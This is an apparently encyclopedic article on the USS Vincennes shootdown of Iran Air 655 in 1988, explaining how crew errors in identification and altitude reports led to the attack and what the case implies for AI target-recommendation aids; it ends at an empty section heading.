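# The USS Vincennes shootdown of Iran Air 655 and the debate over AI target recommendation

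## The shootdown, the ship's combat system and the inquiry

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled half-hour trip from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was climbing inside its assigned air corridor and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but the crew believed they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending toward the ship. Vincennes carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system, which links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis had recorded the airliner's altitude and transponder code correctly.

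People who argue about military artificial intelligence still cite the case, some as a warning about putting computers at the center of decisions to fire, and others as evidence that the computer was right and the crew should have relied on it.

### The Gulf in the summer of 1988

Iran and Iraq had been at war for nearly eight years when the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. In 1984 Iraq began attacking ships to cut Iran's oil revenue, and Iran attacked tankers in return, starting a "tanker war" alongside the fighting on land. The United States entered it in 1987, when the Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers sailing under the American flag. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that Iran made 88 attacks on ships in 1987. This report of the Navy inquiry is the main source for almost everything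 written on the case since.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with an Exocet missile and killed 37 sailors. The ship had eleven minutes' warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988), and naval investigators urged courts-martial for the captain and the weapons officer because they had not reacted. The Navy instead demoted the captain and let both men retire, and every captain who arrived in the Gulf later knew what had happened to him. The Navy also told commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot first.

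Aircraft from Bandar Abbas were a particular worry because the airfield served both airliners and the Iranian air force. On 18 April 1988, during an American attack on Iranian oil platforms, Iran launched F-4 fighters from there, and USS Wainwright damaged one that ignored warnings and kept closing. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 to the same field. The F-14 was built to fight other aircraft, and Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, writes in *The Fog of War* that American intelligence had no evidence of Iranian F-14s carrying anti-ship missiles but judged it possible. Intelligence reports also warned of some unusual Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend.

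On the morning of 3 July, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw armed Iranian speedboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. Vincennes sent a helicopter to investigate, and at 0615 UTC its crew reported that one of the boats had fired on them. Cox describes the fire as a burst of ten rounds, probably a warning. The two American ships chased the boats at high speed and opened fire at 0643 UTC. According to Cox, the chase took both ships into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. Flight 655 took off at 0647 UTC, four minutes after the ships opened fire.

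### What Aegis did and did not do

The Aegis radar measured the position, height and speed of each aircraft around the ship. Aegis's command and decision system kept a file, which the crew called a track, on each aircraft. It added any answers from IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Aegis repeated the query once a minute. Mode II codes are military, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered with Mode III code 6760, which the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned to it.

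The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* explained that IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but cannot tell a neutral from an enemy. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent Mode III codes and flew along commercial routes, so a civilian code was evidence that an aircraft was an airliner, but far from proof.

The crew saw this information in two places. Each console had a character read-out, a small text display that showed the current height, speed, course, range and transponder codes of the track the operator had selected. The four large screen displays in front of the captain, each 42 inches square, were flat maps that showed tracks as symbols with short typed labels. The maps could not show height in real time, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, crew members had to look down at a read-out and compare successive numbers, or ask someone.

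A data link called Link-11 let ships share tracks automatically. When two ships reported the same aircraft, their computers had to give it a single track number. Vincennes first tracked Flight 655 as 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131, and within roughly a minute Vincennes had adopted that number.

Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, though newspapers in 1988 often assumed that it did. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that people still had to judge this. The radar operators could not judge the size of a contact, so a wide-bodied airliner and a fighter looked alike to them.

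The software had some automatic rules. One would mark an aircraft as an assumed enemy if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 never passed 385 knots on the ship's tapes, so the rule did not apply. People supplied every label that mattered: one operator entered "unknown assumed enemy" first, because standing orders required it for any track coming out of Iran, and another later typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen.

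### The people in the combat information center

The crew directed the fighting from the combat information center, a darkened room of consoles where they monitored the sensors, talked over headsets and advised the captain. Captain Will Rogers III sat facing the large screens. Only he and his tactical action officer, who was running the battle against the boats, could release weapons.

The air-warfare adviser, whose call sign was Golf Whiskey, sat to the captain's left. Vincennes was responsible for air defense across the whole American force in the Gulf, and he handled that job along with the ship's own air picture. He also spoke for the ship on the radio to the admiral in Bahrain. For this deployment, Rogers had changed the ship's standard organization to put his most trusted air-defense officer in that seat.

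The change also weakened the position of the ship's anti-air coordinator, who officially supervised the operators who watched aircraft and prepared the missiles. Because the adviser did much of that work from beside the captain, the inquiry judged that the coordinator had become largely another console operator. He was also inexperienced. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the arrangement had in effect removed a double check on reports from the air consoles.

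The last two members of the group were enlisted men at those consoles. The identification supervisor queried transponders and proposed an identity for each contact. The tactical information coordinator reported tracks to other ships and to the officers in the room. Much of what these men said went over net 15, an internal voice circuit that the ship's doctrine reserved for senior coordinators. On 3 July many other stations had joined the circuit, and it degraded so badly that the crew kept switching between it and a second one.

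### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off at 0647Z, 27 minutes late. This was 10:17 in Iran, but most American accounts use a different clock and give the time as 9:47. The following account of the flight comes from the ship's tapes.

| Time (Z) | Range from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | not given |
| 0648 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 |
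| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | about 350 |
| 0652 | 22 | 9,200 | about 360 |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 |
| 0654:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 |
| 0654:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 |
| 0654:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 |

At 0648 the crew challenged an Iranian P-3 patrol plane 64 miles to the west, and its pilot answered that he would stay clear. From 0649 the crew broadcast warnings to Flight 655, which never answered. They made five calls on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, according to the inquiry's summary. Cox notes that none went out on the air traffic control frequencies. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with his climb and his controllers to monitor the distress channel. Most of the calls addressed an "unidentified" aircraft or an "Iranian fighter" by course and speed, so a pilot could easily have thought they were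 meant for somebody else.

At 0650 the identification supervisor wrongly reported a military transponder code and a possible F-14. The ship's forward gun jammed in the same minute. The adviser then told the staff of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the force commander, that Vincennes would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live data from Vincennes and could not check the identification himself.

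One officer in the room jumped up and said "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. Around then the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

The aircraft came within 20 miles at 0652 and Rogers held his fire, partly because nobody had detected the radar emissions that would point to an F-14. During the next minute he began to hear reports that it was descending, but the tapes show it was still climbing. He had little distance left in which to decide, because the Maverick missiles in Iran's inventory could reach a ship from 13 miles and his own defenses became less effective inside 10 miles.

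The firing sequence depended on people at each stage. The anti-air coordinator had to authorize the equipment to assign a radar to guide the missiles, but he kept pressing the wrong buttons and getting a prompt to select a weapon. Another operator asked the system for the guidance radar more than twenty times without success. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05, and three seconds later the coordinator found the right button. The first missile left the ship at 0654:22 and hit the Airbus at 0654:43. The second followed a moment later. At 0719 Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14.

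### The first account and the inquiry

Crowe briefed reporters at the Pentagon that afternoon, before anyone had read the tapes, and passed on what the crew believed. He said that the airliner had been outside the commercial corridor and descending at about 450 knots, that the missile had struck it between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and that "electronic indications" had marked it as an F-14. His figures are close to those in a message Vincennes sent the same day, which gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, its speed as 445 knots and its code as military.

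The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* soon cited unnamed officials who said radar on both frigates contradicted the descent. They were right about Sides, but the inquiry established that Montgomery never had the airliner on radar. Evidence from Vincennes itself also contradicted the descent. When the Pentagon released the findings on 19 August, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared them with Crowe's statements and found him wrong on speed, height, flight path and transponder. Flight 655 had been inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, about 3.4 miles from the centerline. Crowe himself listed the errors about descent, transponder and corridor that day, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported. His claim that Vincennes had been in international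 waters was refuted only later.

Crist had appointed Fogarty on the day of the shootdown. Fogarty was Crist's director of policy and plans, so the command responsible for the Gulf was investigating itself. He reached Bahrain on 5 July, held hearings from 13 to 19 July and signed his report on 28 July.

The report is unusually valuable because it draws on the ship's magnetic recordings. A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts reconstructed the airliner's path second by second. They could also see which track many of the operators had selected, what data their consoles held and which buttons they pressed. Fogarty's team then added testimony from three ships to that timeline and underlined each event that came from a tape, so readers can tell which events were recorded and which rest on memory. The evidence for the airliner's altitude is especially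 strong because the radar measured it, the aircraft's transponder reported it separately, and both records show a steady climb until the missiles reached the plane.

Memories differed so sharply from this record that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. He drew on their analysis for his opinion that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

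The tapes have one serious gap because the Navy could not extract data from the display system at the captain's end of the room. As a result, nobody can establish what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer did at their own consoles. The evidence on the junior operators is far better than the evidence on the men who advised and decided, but that difference does not show who was at fault. The inquiry also had no data tapes from the other ships. It had a technical report from Iran, written for the International Civil Aviation Organization, but not the flight recorder, the wreckage or the passenger manifest.

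The report carries endorsements from Crist and Crowe. Both accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he received, but they disagreed about the importance of the last report of a descent. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal" and faulted the adviser for not checking it. Crowe doubted that it had been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft still closing on the ship would have looked dangerous anyway. He also held Iran principally responsible, whereas Fogarty had written only that Iran must share responsibility.

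The public copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that Crist proposed a letter of censure for the officer coordinating the ship's air defense, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* attributed the proposal to Fogarty's panel. Crowe advised against the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn.

The inquiry hardly touched some questions. Crowe acknowledged that it did not focus on the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into such confined water, though Cox records that the Navy's most senior officer had objected to that decision. The public version also left out the ship's entry into Iranian waters. According to a critical account from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Iranian boats turned toward Vincennes only after Rogers had received permission to fire on them. Aegis recorded the time of that turn, but it did not become public until Crowe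 testified to Congress in 1992. The timing matters because Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all cite pressure on the crew to explain its mistakes, and much of that pressure came from the gun battle. If Rogers brought on the battle himself, the pressure explains less than they suggest.

The political scientist Gene Rochlin argued in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990) that Navy tradition had led the inquiry to focus on whether the captain was justified given what he knew. The better question, in his view, was how the captain's information came to be so wrong. Fogarty did address that question, but not deeply enough to answer it.

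Iran's suit over the shootdown, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (International Court of Justice, 1996), ended without a judgment when the two governments signed the *Settlement Agreement*. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million for this and other claims, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims.

### Why a 1988 tracking system comes up in arguments about AI

AI target recommendation means software, usually trained on data, that proposes what an object is or whether to strike it and leaves the approval to a person. Aegis made no such proposal about Flight 655 in 1988, but the crew's situation was similar. A computer processed sensor data and displayed it on screens, and a few people with very little time had to decide whether to kill based on what they saw and heard. Anyone who relies on human approval as the safeguard in a modern system has to ask how well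 that approval works under pressure. Vincennes is a rare case in which the machine's data can be compared with records of what the crew believed.

The debate draws repeatedly on two terms from research on how people use machines. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct output in favor of one's own judgment. Fogarty wrote in his report that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the computer's information, which gives some support to those who see the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion.

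Rochlin saw the opposite danger, that military organizations were using computers to extend control into settings that only allow management. Control, in his terms, requires a reliable model of events and good information to feed it, while management means accepting uncertainty and correcting mistakes along the way. In tightly connected systems, he argued, a wrong picture of events spreads before anyone can catch it. He pointed out that Sides, a less sophisticated ship, had judged the same aircraft correctly "in precisely the same circumstances." That overstates the similarity, because the crew of Sides were not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying straight at them.

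Both terms also assume that one can identify the machine's output, which is hard to do on Vincennes. The height on a read-out was a measurement, but a crew member had typed in the "F-14" on the captain's large screen. Both appeared on the same equipment, and nothing marked the "F-14" as less certain.

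## How the airliner came to be labeled an F-14

The crew of Vincennes marked Flight 655 as a probable enemy almost as soon as it took off, when they knew little about it except where it had come from. A standing rule dating from May 1988 classed every track from Iran as an "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator applied it as the airliner crossed the coast.

The assumed-enemy label was routine, because a rule applied it to every flight out of Iran. The only other aircraft that carried it at that moment was the Iranian P-3 patrol plane to the west. Seven minutes later, with the missiles already in the air, the same operator gave it to an Iranian C-130 transport that had just left Bandar Abbas. The label did not authorize anyone to shoot. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the rules of engagement required positive identification before a captain declared an aircraft hostile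 and fired on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But under the labeling rule, an aircraft stayed an assumed enemy until somebody found a reason to change the entry. The findings the Pentagon released in August 1988 included the label but not the rule, so readers at the time could not tell that the label was routine.

### A search that missed the flight

When the track appeared, the identification supervisor looked for it in an airline schedule at his console but did not find it. Flight 655 should have been there, because on 28 June the force commander's staff had sent every ship a list that showed it leaving Bandar Abbas at 9:50 local time on Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. Cox writes that the anti-air coordinator had a sailor check the published schedule and was told it showed no such flight. Cox blames the error on the dark room, the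 time zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

In *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, Scott Shuger describes a crew member searching desperately through hundreds of pages of small print in the Official Airline Guide, which did list the flight. Shuger, a former naval officer who had served in the Gulf, was appalled that nobody had written the day's flights on a status board or stored them in the ship's computers. Fogarty found that the captain and his senior watch officers had regularly reviewed airline schedules, so Shuger goes too far when he claims that nobody in the area had taken an interest in them before then. But reading a schedule earlier in the week does little to help someone find one departure in seconds. Fogarty also thought that ships had too little current information on airline schedules, routes and transponder codes. More than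 a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and the list of 28 June was the first that the force had sent out.

The delay also made the airliner look more like a fighter. Flight 655 was the only civilian flight due out of Bandar Abbas before 12:40, so a departure at 10:17 matched no scheduled time. It was much closer to the pattern of the F-14s, which had flown a patrol from the field on each of the previous eight days, starting at 10:30 on three of the last four. Crowe later listed the 27-minute delay among the reasons for suspicion, though late departures are common for airliners.

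### A military code from the wrong place

At 0650 the identification supervisor announced over the voice net that he had read Mode II code 1100 and had a possible F-14. The crew recognized the code because American intelligence had linked it to Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 had not sent that code. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with a Mode II transponder, and the tapes show only the civilian code.

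The ship made automatic queries and attached each answer to a track. The supervisor could also make queries by hand from a separate panel, the remote control indicator, but a code that appeared there did not necessarily belong to any track. The panel used an interrogation gate, a window that the operator placed over one area to see replies from that area only.

Selecting a track did not make the gate follow it. Fogarty's analysts concluded that the supervisor had selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. On his screen the symbol moved toward the ship, but the gate would stay over the airfield until he moved it by hand. By 0649 the airliner was about seven miles closer to the ship than when the radar first picked it up, and by 0650 it was 13 miles closer. If a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas answered a query during that time, its code would appear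 on the supervisor's panel while he believed he was querying Flight 655.

The airliner was flying almost straight from the airfield to the ship, and its bearing from Vincennes was 025 degrees at 0647, 0648 and 0650. An antenna aimed at Flight 655 was therefore also aimed at the runway behind it, and only distance could show whether a reply had come from the airliner or from an aircraft at the airfield.

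A parked aircraft more than 40 miles away would normally be below the horizon and out of reach. But that morning the air over the Gulf formed ducts, layers that trap radio waves near the surface and carry them much farther than usual. Navy specialists calculated that one duct reached up to about 485 feet and another to about 78 feet, and that both would carry IFF signals well. The ship's radar data confirmed the ducting.

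The position of the gate is the better-supported part of this explanation, because it comes from analysis of the ship's data. Nobody knows which aircraft replied. Fogarty thought it could have been a C-130, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground. Crist called the idea plausible but impossible to verify, and Crowe called it a possibility. Cox, writing thirty years later, states as fact that the operator matched a signal from a plane on the ground to the one taking off. Fogarty also suggested that operators may have confused Mode II code 1100 with Mode I code 11, which the Iranian C-130 was sending. The C-130 did not take off until 0654, so this could explain a report at 0650 only if its transponder was already on at the airfield.

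The Mode II reading of 1100 rests on testimony, since the tapes contain no Mode II code for the flight. The supervisor, the anti-air coordinator and another operator all remembered seeing it. But the supervisor incorrectly remembered the airliner's Mode III code as 6675, an error Fogarty attributed to imperfect recall. The supervisor did announce an F-14 at the time, and recordings caught his colleagues repeating it within about a minute, so he did not invent it afterward to justify the shooting.

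Evidence against the Mode II report was available in the same room. The command and decision system held only Mode III 6760. The tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply. The crew could still take the aircraft for an F-14, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both modes, which according to Cox is why the anti-air coordinator accepted the Mode II report. On that reasoning, a civilian code fitted a fighter as well as an airliner, and the only evidence against an F-14 was the lack of another Mode II reply. A missing reply is easy to overlook during a gun battle.

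### From a possible F-14 to an F-14

The supervisor had called the aircraft only a "possible" F-14, but in the inquiry's timeline the crew dropped that qualification within the minute. The tactical information coordinator reported the track to other units as "Astro," the code word for an F-14. The air-warfare adviser told the admiral's staff that an Iranian F-14 was inbound, and a third man typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen display. At 0651 the coordinator passed the identification to the aircraft carrier Forrestal. The tactical action officer on another warship, Sides, later recalled that he first noticed the aircraft when he heard Vincennes call it an F-14. The captain, the admiral and the two other ships had all received the same uncertain reading, and none of them could see that it came from a single panel. Only one officer suggested that the aircraft was a commercial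 flight, and the crew kept the F-14 identification, mostly for psychological reasons.

The label also changed how the crew addressed the aircraft. On the military distress frequency they first called an "unidentified Iranian aircraft," then an "Iranian fighter," and at 0652 an "Iranian F-14." On the international frequency, where an airline pilot was more likely to be listening, they said only "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. The clearest call came from Sides, whose warning included the aircraft's Mode III code, which the pilot would have recognized as his own. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy later acknowledged that this was the only transmission he could not have mistaken for a call to someone else, and it went out about 40 seconds before the launch. The Vincennes crew had had the correct code since 0647 and could have used it in every warning.

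Some of the crew believed that the F-14 report had a second source, the ship's signals intelligence cell. Several people, including the adviser, remembered hearing the cell announce F-14s at about the time of takeoff. Another operator remembered a "possible F-4." The man on duty in the cell denied reporting an F-14. Fogarty judged that the cell probably had raised the first alert and that, in any case, the crew believed it had. Crist wrote that, whatever had happened in the cell, the supervisor's report and the entry in the system had together formed a "positive, authoritative identification."

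Fogarty's opinion on this point looks weak. He also found that Vincennes had no advance indication of Iranian air activity from its own sensors or from outside, so it is hard to see what the cell could have based an announcement on. Even if the memory was false, it would have mattered. A crew member who thought he had heard from the intelligence cell and then heard a military code read out would naturally conclude that two independent sources agreed.

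### Would the ship have fired without the label?

Crowe argued that the false identification changed little. He thought that without it the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile," the crew would probably have done nothing differently in the few minutes they had, and Rogers would have been obliged to treat the aircraft as he would an F-14. He also thought correct IFF information would not have ruled out a threat, because an attacker could send a civilian code as a disguise or send nothing at all, as Iranian F-4s had done throughout 18 April. Shuger dismissed Crowe's claim that the errors were not crucial as "PR-speak" that keeps the military from learning from its mistakes. The claim may have that effect, but this does not show that Crowe was wrong.

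Part of Crowe's case is sound. The aircraft had taken off from a field that fighters used, was flying toward the ship and did not answer. Fogarty agreed that a commander could not ignore such an aircraft merely because it sent a civilian code inside an air corridor. The captain of Sides provides some indirect support, since he gave more weight to the aircraft's course than to its label. His ship had received the F-14 report, yet he judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would take it past him and partly because of what he knew about the F-14's ability to attack ships.

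The claim that Rogers had to treat both labels alike is harder to defend. The P-3 was an assumed enemy too, and the crew challenged it, got an answer and left it alone. The first reason Less gave for agreeing to the engagement was that Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14. The label also affected how Rogers read other evidence. The absence of radar emissions had helped persuade him to wait at 20 miles, but he also reasoned that an F-14 could attack with its radar off, so once he thought he was facing one, the lack of emissions no longer did much to reassure him.

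Crowe maintained that even together the errors would not have changed the picture decisively, but he did not consider in his endorsement whether one error had led to another. Fogarty concluded that the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator became convinced they were facing an F-14 after the Mode II report, and that the coordinator then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. If so, the label probably helped produce the later reports of a descent, and without it Rogers might never have heard them. He could still have fired on an unidentified aircraft that kept coming, but the crew would have been very unlikely to give him the same picture.

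If Crowe was right, the standing rule was more dangerous than the misread code because it applied to every airliner that left Iran. The misreading was an accident that required a badly placed gate and unusual weather.

### The remedies and the problem for AI aids

Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track automatically, and that it review how it trained IFF operators. Crist said he would have the rule on "all" tracks from Iran corrected, along with the criteria for marking an aircraft as commercial. Fogarty also recommended that warnings begin with the aircraft's transponder code, but Crist rejected this because he considered the force commander's revised warning adequate.

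The gate and the rule correspond to two problems that a modern AI aid could easily have. If software had received code 1100 as part of Flight 655's track, "F-14" would have been a reasonable output, given the intelligence about the code. Better training data on fighters and airliners would not have helped, because the mistake came earlier, when someone matched a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft. A developer who tested the software only on correctly matched data would never see this failure. Automation did better than the manual process here, since the automatic queries on Vincennes kept codes and tracks together and the manual panel did not.

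Software also needs some output for objects it cannot identify, and if that output is "assumed enemy," the designers have to decide what evidence is enough to overturn it. For Flight 655, few kinds of evidence would have been enough. Crowe discounted the civilian code and the air corridor because an attacker could imitate both. Fogarty thought a crew would probably not see an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but controllers had cleared this one to only 14,000. The only evidence left would have been the pilot turning away or answering the radio, and he probably never heard the calls.

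## How a climbing aircraft was reported as descending

Fogarty's team could partly explain the misread military code, because the ship's data showed where the operator had left the gate. They had less success explaining the reports that Flight 655 was descending, which Crowe called "by far the most puzzling mistake" of the day. The tactical information coordinator did the most to spread those reports, even though his console showed the airliner's correct altitude.

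### The recorded heights and the remembered ones

The table compares the ship's own data with heights that crew members gave the inquiry or sent to headquarters.

| Range (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Height the crew remembered or reported (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2,500 | none |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 9,800 at 38 to 40 miles (air-warfare adviser) |
| 34 | 6,160 | 9,000 (identification supervisor) |
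| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 (operator who labeled the flight an assumed enemy) |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 (combat systems coordinator) |
| 16 | 11,230 | at 15 miles: 11,000 (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 (an air controller) |
| 12 | 12,370 | a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 (radar controller, who heard it from others) |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling (tactical information coordinator); 7,800 (operator who labeled the flight) |
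| 9 | between 12,950 and 13,500 | 7,800 and descending (message to headquarters) |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | at 6 miles: 7,800 (air controller supervisor); 7,000 (missile operator) |

The remembered heights are too high early in the flight, by more than 5,000 feet in the adviser's case, and most are far too low near the end. Someone who believed the aircraft had been at 12,000 feet at 25 miles and 7,800 feet at 10 miles would naturally remember a descent.

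At least a dozen people on Vincennes told the inquiry that the aircraft had come down, or gave a late height that was thousands of feet too low. Several of them were repeating what they had heard. The radar controller's console had no height read-out. Crowe counted three crew members who supported the coordinator's belief and doubted that they had all reached it independently. The combat systems coordinator said he never saw the aircraft descend.

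The crew of Sides, who were not in a gun battle, also remembered the airliner's height poorly. The ship's tactical action officer recalled it at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots in the minute after takeoff, when it was at 2,500 feet and 232 knots. But the men on Sides who described a trend remembered a climb. Ordinary forgetfulness can explain the wrong numbers on both ships, but not why so many people on Vincennes alone remembered a descent.

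Vincennes sent out the airliner's correct altitude the whole time. In the radio warnings, crew members read out 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The ship's computers sent other ships altitudes of 8,500 feet, then 10,500, 12,500 and 13,000 over the data link. The last two data link messages went out in the same minute that Rogers turned the firing key.

The message to headquarters that evening also overstated the aircraft's speed, at 445 knots against about 380 in the command and decision system. It gave the civilian code as 6675, which was wrong. The identification supervisor remembered the same code, height and speed, so either he was the message's main source or he picked up its figures before he testified. The message gave roughly the right bearing and range, but it put the aircraft on a course of 185 degrees, the exact reverse of the aircraft's bearing from the ship, which would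 have taken it straight toward Vincennes. The tapes show a course of about 210 degrees.

### When the false reports began

Fogarty concluded that the captain, Rogers, was given correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 0653:45. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05. Crowe estimated that the first false report came when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

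These times are less certain than they look. The coordinator spoke on net 15 and its backup, net 16, and the U.S. Department of Defense report doesn't list either among the voice circuits the ship was recording. The investigators knew the airliner's altitude to the second, but they had to rely mainly on memory for what people said about it. Some operators remembered a descent starting at 20 miles or earlier. Crist wrote that the adviser had told Rogers about it during the final minute and forty seconds, a period several times longer than Crowe's estimate.

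By the coordinator's account, his reports of a descent came very late. He remembered no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and said he reported the aircraft falling at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Rogers authorized the missiles when the airliner was 11 miles away. If both are right, the coordinator's first false report reached Rogers at about the moment he was turning the key. But Rogers and his adviser both remembered hearing of a descent before the decision, so the coordinator was probably wrong about the distance.

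### Range mistaken for height

Fogarty suggested two ways the aircraft's range might have been confused with its altitude. The coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners might have taken the numbers for thousands of feet. Or he might have misread his character readout and swapped the two figures.

Either mistake was easy to make because, for the last half minute, the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were both between about 10 and 15. As the range fell from 15 miles to 12, the altitude rose from a little above 11,000 feet to 12,370. Anyone who heard "twelve" on a crowded circuit could have taken it for the range or the altitude.

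Two details in the testimony fit a swap particularly well. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, although its real height was nearly 13,000. And Crist wrote that he had reported it losing height "at 1,000 feet per mile." Someone who misread the range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet would see it fall by exactly 1,000 feet for every mile the aircraft flew toward the ship. This match is the best evidence for the swap, although Fogarty did not make this argument and a round figure like 1,000 could be a coincidence.

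The explanation that only the listeners confused range with height is harder to accept, because the coordinator testified that he himself had reported a falling height. He also remembered giving range and height together once a mile after 11 miles, so his listeners should have heard both numbers. Neither explanation accounts for the people who remembered a descent beginning at 20 or 25 miles. Confusing range with height also doesn't explain the figure of 7,800 feet, because the aircraft was still 10 miles away when the first missile left the ship.

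Crist rejected the idea that the coordinator had been reading his display at all. He thought the most reasonable explanation was psychological, that the coordinator's mind had rejected data that did not fit an attack. A swap is compatible with that explanation, since a tired man who expects an attack can misread one number, and his expectation makes him less likely to notice the mistake.

### The fall after the missiles hit

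The figure of 7,800 feet was probably the airliner's altitude as it fell. The first missile struck at 0654:43. The tapes show the airliner at 10,500 feet at 0655:04, 8,300 feet at 0655:14 and 6,500 feet at 0655:24, so it passed 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the hit. Fogarty concluded that the air controller supervisor was remembering this altitude, although the supervisor believed he had noted it at the moment of impact.

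Fogarty applied this explanation to only one man, but it probably applies to others. The operator who had labeled the flight an assumed enemy remembered it at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away, and said he could not get the number out of his mind. The man broadcasting on the international distress frequency remembered that altitude from even earlier, when Sides was giving its warning. The command and decision system had no such altitude for the aircraft until after it was hit. Another crew member remembered hearing "7800" after the shot. If someone announced the figure as the airliner fell, several people could have misremembered it as coming from different points earlier in the flight.

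This is the best explanation of the message to headquarters, which the ship sent hours later, but it cannot explain why Rogers heard about a descent before he fired. Unless he and his adviser were both mistaken about the order of events, someone reported a falling altitude while the aircraft was still climbing, and explaining that report still requires some kind of misreading or misperception.

### The track number that came back

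A more elaborate theory involves the change of track number. When Vincennes adopted the number 4131 from Sides, its computers correctly matched the two tracks and sent a message dropping the airliner's old number, 4474. But at 0651 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense timeline, one operator on Vincennes selected the new track 4474 for five seconds during the next minute. His read-out would have shown a range of 110 miles, a height of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. About forty seconds later, the track number disappeared from the ship's system.

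The theory is that somebody still thought of the airliner as 4474, asked for or looked up that number, and got data on the wrong aircraft. Fogarty ruled out a crossover in the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out a person using the old number. Later writers on interfaces and data quality revived the idea. Fisher and Kingma's analysis attributes the shootdown partly to bad information, and *A Contextual Data Quality Analysis for Credit Risk Management in Financial Institutions* lists it among disasters to which poor data contributed.

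Two coincidences make the theory plausible. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and crew members attributed speeds of 445 and 450 knots to the airliner, which never exceeded 385. The operator who had labeled the flight an assumed enemy also remembered it at 12,000 feet at a range of 25 miles, then descending. Someone who saw the distant aircraft's altitude of 11,900 feet and then the airliner's, about 9,000 feet, would have thought the airliner had descended nearly 3,000 feet.

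The rest of the evidence is against it. The tapes covered that operator's console, but the inquiry's timeline shows only the one other man selecting 4474. The tactical information coordinator knew about the change, since he recalled it happening when the aircraft was more than 30 miles away. The old number was gone from the system by about 0653:45, so nobody could have looked it up in the last 20 seconds before the decision. The timeline also gives only one height for the distant aircraft and doesn't indicate whether it was descending.

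The theory cannot be ruled out entirely, because the Navy could not extract the record of what the captain, his adviser and the tactical action officer selected. But there is no direct evidence that any of them used the old number. The theory describes a real weakness in the system, but not an established cause of this error.

Reused track numbers would still be a hazard for an AI aid. If asked about track 4474 at 0652, the software could have correctly reported the altitude of a different aircraft over another body of water.

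### A number without a trend

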